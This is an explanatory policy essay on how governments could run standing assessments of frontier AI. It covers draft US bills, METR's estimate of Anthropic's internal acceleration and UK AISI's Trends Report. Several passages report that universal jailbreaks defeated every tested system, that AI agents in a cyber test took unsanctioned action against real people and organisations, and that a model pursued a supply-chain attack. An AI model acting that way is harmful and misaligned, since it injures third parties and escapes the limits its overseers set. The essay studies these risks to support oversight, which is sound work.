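# Standing government assessment of frontier AI: designing the report and getting the data from developers

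## What a standing assessment is and why governments want one

A standing assessment of frontier AI is an official report on what the most capable AI systems can do, how fast that is changing and what risks follow. A government body with a continuing mandate publishes it on a schedule, so that readers can compare one edition with the last. Governments have long done something similar for inflation and disease, but the practice is new in AI. The Frontier AI Trends Report from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is an early example. Governments want such reports because a handful of companies build the most capable systems and learn what they can do long before any official does.

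Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). Under this definition, the boundary moves with the technology and with the tools and permissions a model has. Legislators usually want a test that companies can apply to themselves. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would classify a frontier developer as large once its annual revenue passes $500 million. An assessment can use the looser definition because its writers only have to decide which models to study each time, but a law that compels companies to hand over data probably needs a more precise one.

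A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions. Evaluators typically give the model a set of tasks, such as software engineering problems, with specified tools and a limit on time or computation, then score its work. Each evaluation measures one model at one point in time. A standing assessment needs many such results, comparable across developers and over years. It also needs evidence that tests don't provide, such as how companies use their models and whether safeguards worked.

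Four other kinds of document cover some of the same ground, and it is easy to take one of them for the whole thing.

| Document | Subject | Author | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing assessment | Frontier AI as a field, over time | Government body with a continuing mandate | Fixed schedule |
| Pre-release evaluation | One model | Government institute or other outside tester | Before public release |
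| Incident report | One event | Usually the developer | After harm or a near miss |
| System card | One model | Its developer | Usually at release |
| Research review | Published evidence | Panel of experts | Varies |

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluates models before release under agreements with developers. These evaluations can catch problems before the public is exposed to them, but they start only when a release is planned. Daniel Ho of Stanford University said that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", and urged lawmakers to add reporting of adverse events (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Some lawmakers have already done this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares four enacted or proposed frontier AI regimes, including California's SB 53, which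 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York's RAISE Act, which gives them 72 hours. But a dangerous capability that has not yet hurt anyone produces no incident to report.

A system card does cover capabilities that nobody has misused yet, but the developer picks the tests and writes the conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a similar document, the risk report that the developer Anthropic issued in February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. That does not mean the conclusion was false, but a reader with only the published text would have had trouble showing even that the support was inadequate.

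The International AI Safety Report (2026) is the closest in breadth to a standing assessment. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and its second edition appeared in February 2026, a year after the first. A review like this can weigh the published evidence better than any single official could, but it has all the same gaps as that evidence.

Two US bills add to the confusion. In *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, "assessment" means a review in which a licensed outside organisation judges how one very large developer manages catastrophic risk. The *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require the government to assess China's AI capabilities within 180 days of enactment and then annually for three years, so it would not cover American developers.

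### What developers know first

A developer finishes training a model weeks or months before the public sees it, and may start using it internally straight away. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Officials can learn about a released model from users, independent researchers, journalists and rival firms, but they have none of these sources for a model used only internally. An internal model may also run with fewer restrictions than the public version. Companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research, and can let internal systems change experimental code or launch training runs.

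Regulators face a circular problem because they have to know that an internal system exists before they can ask about it. Under the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, officials could request a company's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

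In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list information that developers could reveal about their internal models. Officials lack this information, which includes the share of a company's computation for running models that goes to internal ones, how long those models work without human steering, what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how the company has tried to break its own safeguards. As an example of such testing, the paper cites David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Developers have respectable reasons to withhold such details, which can help competitors or show attackers what to evade, but they also decide for themselves what to publish.

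On 5 November 2026, after working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, METR published an estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research, though it called that share very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the models behind the acceleration included three that Anthropic had not released, whose training runs ended between July and October.

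An official who relied on public documents would have had a different picture. Anthropic issued a public risk report in August, but METR, which also saw a private version, judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's own figure may be too high. Its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and the baseline years may have been unusually slow. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also wrote that outsiders and policymakers struggle to gauge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

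People can want this fixed without expecting a catastrophe. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They still recommend giving government more visibility into automated AI research, one of several measures they think are worth taking even if the risks prove unlikely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is far more worried and reaches a similar conclusion, that a state that may later want to slow or steer AI development must be able to monitor training within its borders.

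### The proposals of 2021 and 2023

The idea that governments should track AI systematically predates the current generation of models. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) distinguished measurement, or gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, from monitoring, or repeating the measurement to detect changes. It proposed that governments measure systems already in use, along the lines of a 2019 exercise in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found that accuracy differed between demographic groups. It also proposed that officials follow AI research through publication counts, benchmark scores and the computing power used to produce published results.

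Under Whittlestone and Clark's plan, governments would set the objectives and keep the core datasets and tools, but could contract out much of the rest. Outside institutes lacked a government's access to data and might not last. Officials could use the results to check compliance with regulation, direct research funding, compare countries and get early warning of new risks. Because a measurement body might produce figures no policymaker needed, Whittlestone and Clark advised starting with small pilots, each tied to a specific policy problem. Without government measurement, they predicted, the information gap between governments and companies would widen, new deployments would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried lawmaking, and privately funded bodies would take over the measuring in ways that suited commercial interests.

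The proposal's limit on access to company information is now outdated. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments would analyse what was commercially available and would not seek more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer could expect, though they allowed for confidential exchanges about security threats. That limit probably made the idea easier to accept in 2021, but today it would deny officials nearly all the evidence on which METR based its November estimate.

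Two years later, *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, produced with government support, dropped the restriction. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, its training compute and how the company had built the dataset, for reasons of competition and safety. The institute surveyed existing trackers and found that even systematic ones, such as the research group Epoch's database of large models, depended on what developers published and would therefore miss unreleased models. Unlike private trackers, government could require standardised reporting of quantities such as compute. It could also receive commercially sensitive information in confidence, under a statutory duty if companies would not volunteer it. The institute proposed pilots that could begin at once, including a national repository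 of AI harms, regular collection of data on compute use, and a request that companies tell the government when they planned large training runs. It did not settle which legal powers a full system would need.

Governments have since built a fair amount of this. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists AI safety institutes, safety frameworks that governments encourage and sometimes require, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, and updated national risk registers. Some countries therefore have the in-house expertise that Whittlestone and Clark asked for, and incident reporting has gone from a pilot proposal to law. The risk registers help less, because they can leave out the uncertain, novel risks behind much of the worry about advanced AI. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, excludes emerging risks beyond a two-year horizon or below an assessed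 likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year.

Governments have done the least to collect routine data from inside developers. California requires companies to submit quarterly summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of models, but Kwon and Casper point out that companies keep the underlying evaluation data and that the law provides no independent check. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Washington on 4 December 2026, one of them still a discussion draft.

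### Whether private trackers are enough

A sceptic can answer that the field already tracks itself, and faster than a ministry would. Companies publish benchmark scores. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) is the ninth edition of an annual survey that also grades its own past predictions. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR set a goal of regular industry-wide assessments of the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looks much like a privately run standing assessment. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed each company as a whole and planned to repeat the exercise. Such work also gets noticed. Two weeks after the November report on Anthropic, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) credited it with sparking a new level of alarm about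 AI catastrophe.

Trackers that use only public information cannot see inside developers, and this can change their conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. That argument fails once the internal models are included. Benchmark scores also have defects. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that they do not show how a system reached its score, and that the score may not carry over to other tasks if test questions have leaked into the training data.

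METR is a harder case because it had access to a developer's internal information, but the terms of that access were weak. *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升* (Wu, 2026), a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that METR chose its own methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse requests for information and delete non-public material before publication. The deletions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, the analysis of specific bottlenecks and predictions about future models. METR said they removed most of the evidence it had found most useful, so the public had to take its judgement on trust. McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. That is a fair reason not to publish the material, even in a government report, but a much weaker reason to keep it from officials who could read it in confidence.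 A company can also avoid this kind of scrutiny altogether by never inviting METR in.

However, government assessors who depended on the same invitations would see no more than METR did. A government can add the legal power to require data and a mandate that continues even if a company changes its mind. Without them, a standing assessment would be just another tracker, published by a government.

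A government has to write the mandate first, because the questions it wants answered determine what its assessors measure. Measuring shows which of those questions the available evidence can't answer. If the assessors publish a list of these gaps, developers and legislators can see which data is still needed and who holds it. The next step is to get access to that data, through agreements with companies or by law if they don't cooperate. The assessors must then check what they receive and decide how much of it to publish. Throughout, they need protection from both the companies they write about and the government that employs them.

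## Writing the mandate: questions, schedule and audience

A mandate is the instruction, usually a clause in a statute, under which an official body reports. For a standing assessment of frontier AI, it has to specify which questions the assessors answer and which models they cover, including whether they cover foreign ones. It also has to specify how often a full report appears, what the assessors issue between full reports, who receives the full report, how much of it the public can read, and whether the assessors must list the data they could not get. If the mandate leaves any of these open, officials will decide it separately for each edition, and readers may not be able to compare one year with the next.

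Four American proposals handle these choices differently. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the same day. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. The fourth proposal is the China AI Power Report Act, from Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner.

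### The yearly report in the June draft

The June draft would write CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, into law. The centre would "evaluate AI systems and monitor AI progress", according to the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). The bill text also requires an annual report on that progress, which the summary does not mention. The centre's director would have to send it to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee within 90 days of the President's budget.

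The report has seven required items. Four concern the centre's own budget, goals, staffing gaps and coordination with other agencies. The other three are closer to a standing assessment. The director would have to assess trends in chips, energy, computing infrastructure and workforce, compare American and foreign capabilities, and describe any new security-relevant abilities that AI systems have or could plausibly gain "in the upcoming years".

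Even that part has gaps. Elsewhere the draft requires the director to monitor overall trends in AI progress, including progress towards "key milestones", but the director would not have to put the results in the yearly report. No clause requires a comparison with the previous edition, or any account of safeguards or of models that companies use only internally. The item on strategic bottlenecks also refers to the wrong paragraph, one about testing AI systems with allies. Such slips are ordinary in a discussion draft, but this one suggests that nobody had yet read the reporting clause closely.

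*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that Obernolte and Trahan had since turned the frontier AI part of the draft into a stand-alone bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists two recurring reports to Congress: an annual review of the market for licensed AI auditors and a twice-yearly account of emergency orders against dangerous models. Neither covers what AI systems can do. The bill would give officials more power over developers than the June draft did, including the power to suspend a model, but Congress would lose the one regular report on capabilities.

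### Which questions, about which models

Hawley's bill has the best list of questions about American AI. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to analyse the test results, identify key trends and cover questions such as whether AI systems could be used as weapons, copy themselves, deceive the people who run them, make decisions on their own or automate AI development.

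The programme must also develop options for government control of superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", so these findings would arrive as part of a recommendation. A legislator who hates that idea could easily dismiss the test results that come with it. The June draft creates a milder version of this problem for opponents of deregulation, because its yearly report must identify bottlenecks that may warrant action, "including deregulation". Assessors who must propose policy have a reason to pick evidence that supports it, and many readers will suspect them of doing so even if they don't. It is probably safer to confine the report to findings and let others draw up the options.

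OpenAI's blueprint calls for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, without any power to block them. But it warns that "deployment-triggered evaluations alone may not provide governments with sufficient visibility" into how capabilities change over time. The blueprint barely explains why, but its list of priorities makes the reasoning fairly clear. The list includes highly capable internal deployments, companies' internal monitoring, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. All of these can change a great deal without a release.

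Under the June draft, a developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which the draft defines as making it available to a third party. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would not have to publish a report on it. Release dates are also a poor basis for timing evaluations, because companies choose them for commercial reasons. If two rivals released models five months apart, an official comparing the two evaluations would be comparing different moments in a fast-moving field.

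OpenAI's remedy is to have outside organisations certified by CAISI carry out "periodic" technical assessments of the leading developers. Developers would also share "appropriate" measurements of self-improvement with CAISI, which would use the findings to brief policymakers. OpenAI doesn't define either term. It is also an interested party, and the same blueprint would let developers release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, and would override state laws on the same risks. Still, OpenAI is making a concession by proposing outside scrutiny of its unreleased models, and the argument about release dates holds whoever makes it.

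Choosing which models to cover is easier for a report than for a regulation. Under the June draft, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and developers' duties depend on that threshold and on their revenue. The FRONTIER Act summary keeps the threshold and would let officials raise it by rule. Raising it spares smaller companies, but a fixed or rising threshold can miss a model that reaches the same abilities with less computation. The yearly report in the June draft avoids this problem because it covers "artificial intelligence systems" in general. Hawley's bill covers a developer as soon as it takes steps to start training an advanced system, which at least brings in models before release.

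### Why China gets more detail

The China AI Power Report Act would require the Secretaries of Commerce and State to produce a report with sixteen components. For Chinese AI chips, they would have to report details including the transistor count, die size, memory bandwidth, power efficiency and assumed manufacturing cost. For each important Chinese model, they would report its size, training compute and benchmark scores, its abilities in cyber attack and virology, and how far it could automate AI research. They would also report how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) people run through it worldwide. The June draft covers the dangerous abilities of American and foreign systems together in one sentence.

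Other proposals have the same focus. A House Appropriations Committee draft for the 2027 financial year would require the State Department to report on China's AI within 180 days, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities*. That report would use public benchmarks to judge how close Chinese systems are to doing research and improving themselves without people. The *China AI Threat Assessment Act of 2025* would have the Director of National Intelligence produce a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement by the US intelligence agencies, on Chinese AI systems. The Star also reports that a 2026 spending act has already given the National Institute of Standards and Technology $10 million to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate the gap with American ones.

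One reason is surely that officials can write a report on China from intelligence, trade records and tests of published models, without burdening American companies. An equally detailed report on American developers would need information that the companies regard as trade secrets, and they can lobby against the clause requiring it. The June draft deals with this by having the centre measure security from public or volunteered information and from audit reports.

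I think a second reason matters more, which is that Congress already has to decide which chips and manufacturing tools American companies may sell to China. Much of the bill's detail serves that decision. Two of the sixteen components cover smuggled chips and the effectiveness of export controls.

 

No comparable decision about American developers has majority support, so drafters know less about how they would use the figures. Whittlestone and Clark recommended in 2021 that each measurement be tied to a specific policy problem. The China bill's measurements are tied to one, which helps explain why it is so much more precise.

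Another, more innocent explanation is that assessors can telephone an American company with a follow-up question, whereas intelligence agencies need a list of targets in advance. But this only works if the company answers. Hawley's bill is the exception to the general pattern, because it would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing an official request for information. Even that bill mostly details what companies give the government, with much less detail on what the government then tells Congress.

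The China bill effectively requires a domestic assessment too. It directs the Secretaries, where applicable, to compare China's figures with those of the United States and its partners. If officials know only about released American models, they will compare those with whatever intelligence they have on China, and could misjudge the gap in either direction. The bill also requires an annual analysis of how the Chinese Communist Party gains insight into advanced AI, for example by making developers disclose information or provide models to the government. Congress would still lack a dependable way to get such information from American companies.

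### Readers, publication and missing data

| Text | Whose AI | Interval and duration | Recipient | Guaranteed public content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | American and foreign | Yearly; centre's mandate ends after 3 years | Two committees | None in the yearly report |
| OpenAI blueprint | Leading developers | "Periodic"; permanent centre | CAISI, which informs policymakers | Findings of pre-release evaluations only |
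| Risk Evaluation Act | Advanced systems in US commerce | Yearly updates; ends after 7 years unless renewed | Congress | None |
| China AI Power Report Act | Chinese, with US comparison | First report in 180 days, then yearly for 3 years | Seven committees | Chip output, projected output and spread abroad |

A report sent to the wrong committee may have no effect. The June draft would send its report to committees on science and commerce but not to the intelligence committees, although the report's most important item concerns national security. The draft allows the director to send assessments straight to the National Security Council, which would help in an emergency, but does not require it. Husted and Warner's bill sends its report to the intelligence, foreign affairs and commerce committees, and adds a briefing within 90 days, where members can ask about what the report left out.

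The China bill is again the most careful about publication. Its main report must be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, and certain figures must appear in the unclassified part, subject to the protection of secret sources. Without this requirement, cautious officials could move everything interesting to the annex. The June draft has no publication clause for its yearly report. Information a developer gives the centre could not be made public without the developer's consent, and no government could use it to regulate that developer's activity. These promises may well persuade companies to share more, but they also mean that Americans would be more certain to see figures on Chinese chip production than on the abilities of American models.

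None of the four texts requires the assessors to list the data they failed to get. This is the easiest clause to add and perhaps the most useful, because without it a reader can't tell whether a report omits a risk because it is small or because nobody had the evidence. The June draft contains a good model in its section on jobs, but doesn't apply it to the AI systems themselves. Under that section, the Secretary of Labor would publish yearly employment forecasts for AI-sensitive occupations, looking two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would come with a range, an account of its methods and data gaps, and periodic checks of its accuracy, and all of them would be kept in a public archive.

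### How often to report

The right interval between reports depends on how fast frontier AI changes. Evaluators estimate a doubling time by fitting a curve to the results of successive models. If a measured capability doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) over *t* months. Two plausible doubling times give very different amounts of growth between reports.

| Interval between reports | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
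|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 1 year | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 2 years | 8-fold | 34-fold |
| 4 years | 64-fold | about 1,200-fold |

All these figures assume that the fitted trend continues, which it may not. They also describe only the measured quantity, such as the length of task a model can complete, and a model that handles tasks six times as long isn't necessarily six times as dangerous. But the table is enough to rule out some schedules, such as the four-year cycle of the US National Climate Assessment. For most of those four years, an AI report would describe systems that nobody at the frontier still used.

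A report is also out of date on the day it appears. If the assessors stop collecting data four months before publication and readers rely on the report for the following year, the data is sixteen months old by the end. In that time, the capability has grown 4-fold at the slower rate or nearly 11-fold at the faster one. With quarterly updates and a one-month lag, the data would be at most four months old, and the capability would have grown 1.4- to 1.8-fold in that time. Nine of the twelve months saved come from publishing more often, and the other three from cutting the production time.

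Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Under the June draft's timetable, if the President sent a budget at the start of February 2027, the report would be due in early May, seven to ten months after the training ended. A late budget would delay it further. METR published its November estimate one week after it finished working with Anthropic's internal data. A small team studying one company had an easier job than a government covering the whole field, but METR's speed suggests that an official update within weeks is feasible.

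There is still a decent case for a single annual report. It gives assessors time to repeat tests, consult outside experts and argue about what the results mean, and it makes fewer demands on companies. Quarterly figures are also noisy, because a quarter may contain no major release or three, and growth of 1.3-fold can be smaller than the measurement error. Officials who announced a change of trend every three months would often have to take it back, and legislators might stop reading.

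These are mostly objections to writing a full report every quarter. A quarterly update can be a few pages that repeat a small set of indicators, with error ranges, and leave the interpretation to the annual edition. It need not burden companies much, since California already requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. The full report can then concentrate on material that goes out of date more slowly, such as the evidence on safeguards, the reasons for a trend and the quality of the tests. An annual full report seems better than one every two years, because Congress sets budgets annually and a two-year-old judgement about safeguards would probably be out of date. If the updates work well, though, a full report every two years might be enough.

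If assessors learn in the second week of a quarter that a model has a dangerous new ability, they shouldn't wait until the eleventh week to report it. The mandate therefore needs a trigger for unscheduled notices, with a threshold high enough that officials rarely use it.

The June draft would end the centre's mandate three years after enactment, so readers would get about three yearly reports, too few to distinguish a lasting change in the trend from one odd year. Hawley's seven years would be long enough, and quarterly indicators would make either period more informative.

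### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Bills not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The Great American AI Act never got beyond a discussion draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that its offshoot, the FRONTIER Act, went to two House committees on 23 July. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that after the elections Trahan, who wrote the bill with Obernolte, was rewriting it to add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement,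 and that Obernolte had not signed on. Trahan released a new summary on 19 November, but a week later there was still no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). The new disclosures could give a standing assessment some of the data it needs, but they would not create one.

Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress arrives. The Russian newspaper describes a bill that creates CAISI with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. This matches the June draft better than the FRONTIER Act, so the yearly report may still have a chance.

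The other texts have advanced less. Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee when he introduced it in September 2025. Husted and Warner's bill is still a proposal. The American Institute of Physics listed no action on the proposed intelligence estimate after its introduction in December 2025. The State Department directive was in a committee draft, which both chambers and the President would still have to approve. OpenAI's blueprint is not a bill.

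A strong AI law would face President Trump's veto. Rob Wiblin of the advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out that an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, more than the Democrats have. He suggests putting money for CAISI into spending or defence bills that a president can't easily refuse. A reporting mandate might be attached to such a bill, as the State Department directive was meant to be. Congress could also use hearings to ask developers under oath which models they are training and with how much compute. Hearings would produce answers sooner than a new law, but they depend on which members are interested at the time.

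### A short model mandate

A mandate short enough to fit into a spending bill could have eight clauses.

1. *The assessors shall report what the most capable AI models can do in cyber attack, biological and chemical weapons, AI research and evading human control, how each ability has changed since the last edition, and how well safeguards have worked.* Fixed questions make editions comparable. Assessors may add questions, much as the China bill allows for new chip specifications, but should explain in print why they drop one.

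2. *The assessors shall choose models by capability, publish the criteria, and include models that developers use only internally.* The report imposes no duties on companies, so it doesn't need a compute threshold. A rule based on release would miss the models that outsiders know least about.

3. *The assessors shall answer the same questions about foreign models and state their confidence separately.* Comparisons with China need an American baseline, and the evidence for the two will differ in quality.

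4. *A full report shall appear every year on a fixed date for at least seven years.* A date tied to the President's budget can slip, and three editions are too few to show a trend.

5. *The assessors shall update a short list of indicators every quarter, and notify the recipients within 15 days of any finding that would change a main conclusion.* Quarterly updates keep growth between readings to about 1.3- to 1.6-fold on the two doubling times above. Fifteen days is also the time that the June draft would give developers to report a serious safety incident.

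6. *The report shall contain findings without policy recommendations, and shall go on the same day to the President and to the committees on commerce, science, intelligence and spending. The President shall reply in writing within 90 days.* Findings are harder to dismiss when they don't come attached to a policy. Simultaneous delivery makes it harder to bury a report, and the reply gives Congress something to question.

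7. *The main report shall be public, with a confidential annex where necessary. The public part shall always include the trend in each main capability and the number of developers that supplied data.* A required minimum stops officials from moving every awkward figure to the annex, while combined trends can protect most company secrets.

8. *Each edition shall list the data that the assessors sought and did not get, and the conclusions that this weakens.* Readers can then tell a reassuring finding from an absence of evidence, and legislators can see which information they may need to require by law.

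## Measuring capabilities, trends and risks

Under the model mandate, assessors report what frontier AI can do, how each ability has changed and how well safeguards have worked. UK AISI first answered these questions publicly on 18 December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models, starting in November 2023. Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

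### Inside the first Trends Report

The report covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Its topics are cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous work such as simplified AI research, loss of human control, safeguards against misuse, and effects on society. AISI accessed the models through developers' APIs, in some cases before release. It usually ran each task ten times per model, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

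The cheapest tests are question sets that a computer can mark. AISI had two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design. It gave the same questions to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. These human baselines make the models' scores easier to interpret, but a score reported relative to a baseline can sound better than it is. By 2025 the best models beat the biologists by up to 60%, but that was an absolute score of only about 61%.

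Answering questions is very different from doing laboratory work, so AISI also asked models to write full experimental protocols. AI graders scored these out of ten, where a score below five meant that an essential step was missing, and AISI then checked selected protocols in a laboratory. In a separate study, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this compares odds rather than probabilities, a 10% success rate in the internet group would correspond to about 34% in the AI group.

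| Measure | Earlier result | Result by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success (late 2023) | About 50% |
| Software tasks that take a human an hour | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts (2022) | Up to 60% above experts |
| Advice on failed lab experiments | First model above experts (mid-2024) | Up to almost 90% above experts |
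| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The last row is the weakest basis for a trend because it compares only two models. AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. Basic, publicly available methods worked on some recent models. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack, so more capable models aren't reliably better protected. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, nevertheless presented the two-model comparison as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

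Readers can't check that description because AISI's charts don't label the models or companies. AISI said it wanted to show trends, not rank developers. Anonymity probably also makes companies more willing to cooperate. But it hides whether one company accounts for most of the progress, and which companies' safeguards fail in minutes. AISI names models in its individual evaluations, so it could probably name more of them in the Trends Report.

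Definitions also need more care if editions are to be comparable. The report's summary equates apprentice level in cyber security with less than a year of experience, but its glossary gives one to three years. The charts plot each model at its original release date even where AISI tested a later version. This can make older models look more capable than they were at release, and progress look slower than it was.

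The UK government said in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that the report was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks, and that it did not aim to recommend policy. The government did intend to use the findings for policy. The model mandate separates findings from policy in a similar way.

### A year without a second edition

AISI promised regular editions, but in late November 2026 its list of publications still contained no second edition. It had instead published dozens of separate posts, which show how quickly parts of the first edition went out of date.

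In 2025, AISI reported that models still struggled in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where they must carry out a long attack by themselves. In one nine-stage range, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an entire 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of them, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves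 Britain's toughest cyber test*.

The findings on safeguards and behaviour also became dated. In February 2026, AISI described an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the table's figure of seven hours of expert work may no longer mean much. AISI had also said in its 2025 press release that no model in its tests "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". In 2026, it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install.

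An attentive reader could follow all this from the posts, but posts appear when a team finishes a project or a company releases a striking model, and they don't repeat every old measurement. For example, the two biology posts from October 2026 cover specialised biological AI tools, not the 2025 question sets. An official who wants to know whether biology scores rose as fast as cyber scores needs results from the same tests each time, including the unremarkable ones.

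### How evaluators fit a trend

A success rate on a fixed set of tasks can't rise above 100%, which makes it a poor measure of long-run growth. METR's time horizon method instead estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI applies the method to cyber security.

The evaluators first assign a length to each task. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The evaluators then run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its success rate, which usually falls as tasks get longer. A common form of the curve is

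*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *β* sets how sharply success declines. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*β*), which is always shorter. If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

Finally, the evaluators take the best models at each date and plot the logarithm of their horizons against time. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line:

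log₂ *H* = *a* + *m*/*D*

Here *H* is the horizon after *m* months, *a* is the starting level and *D* is the doubling time. The line rises by one unit every *D* months, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

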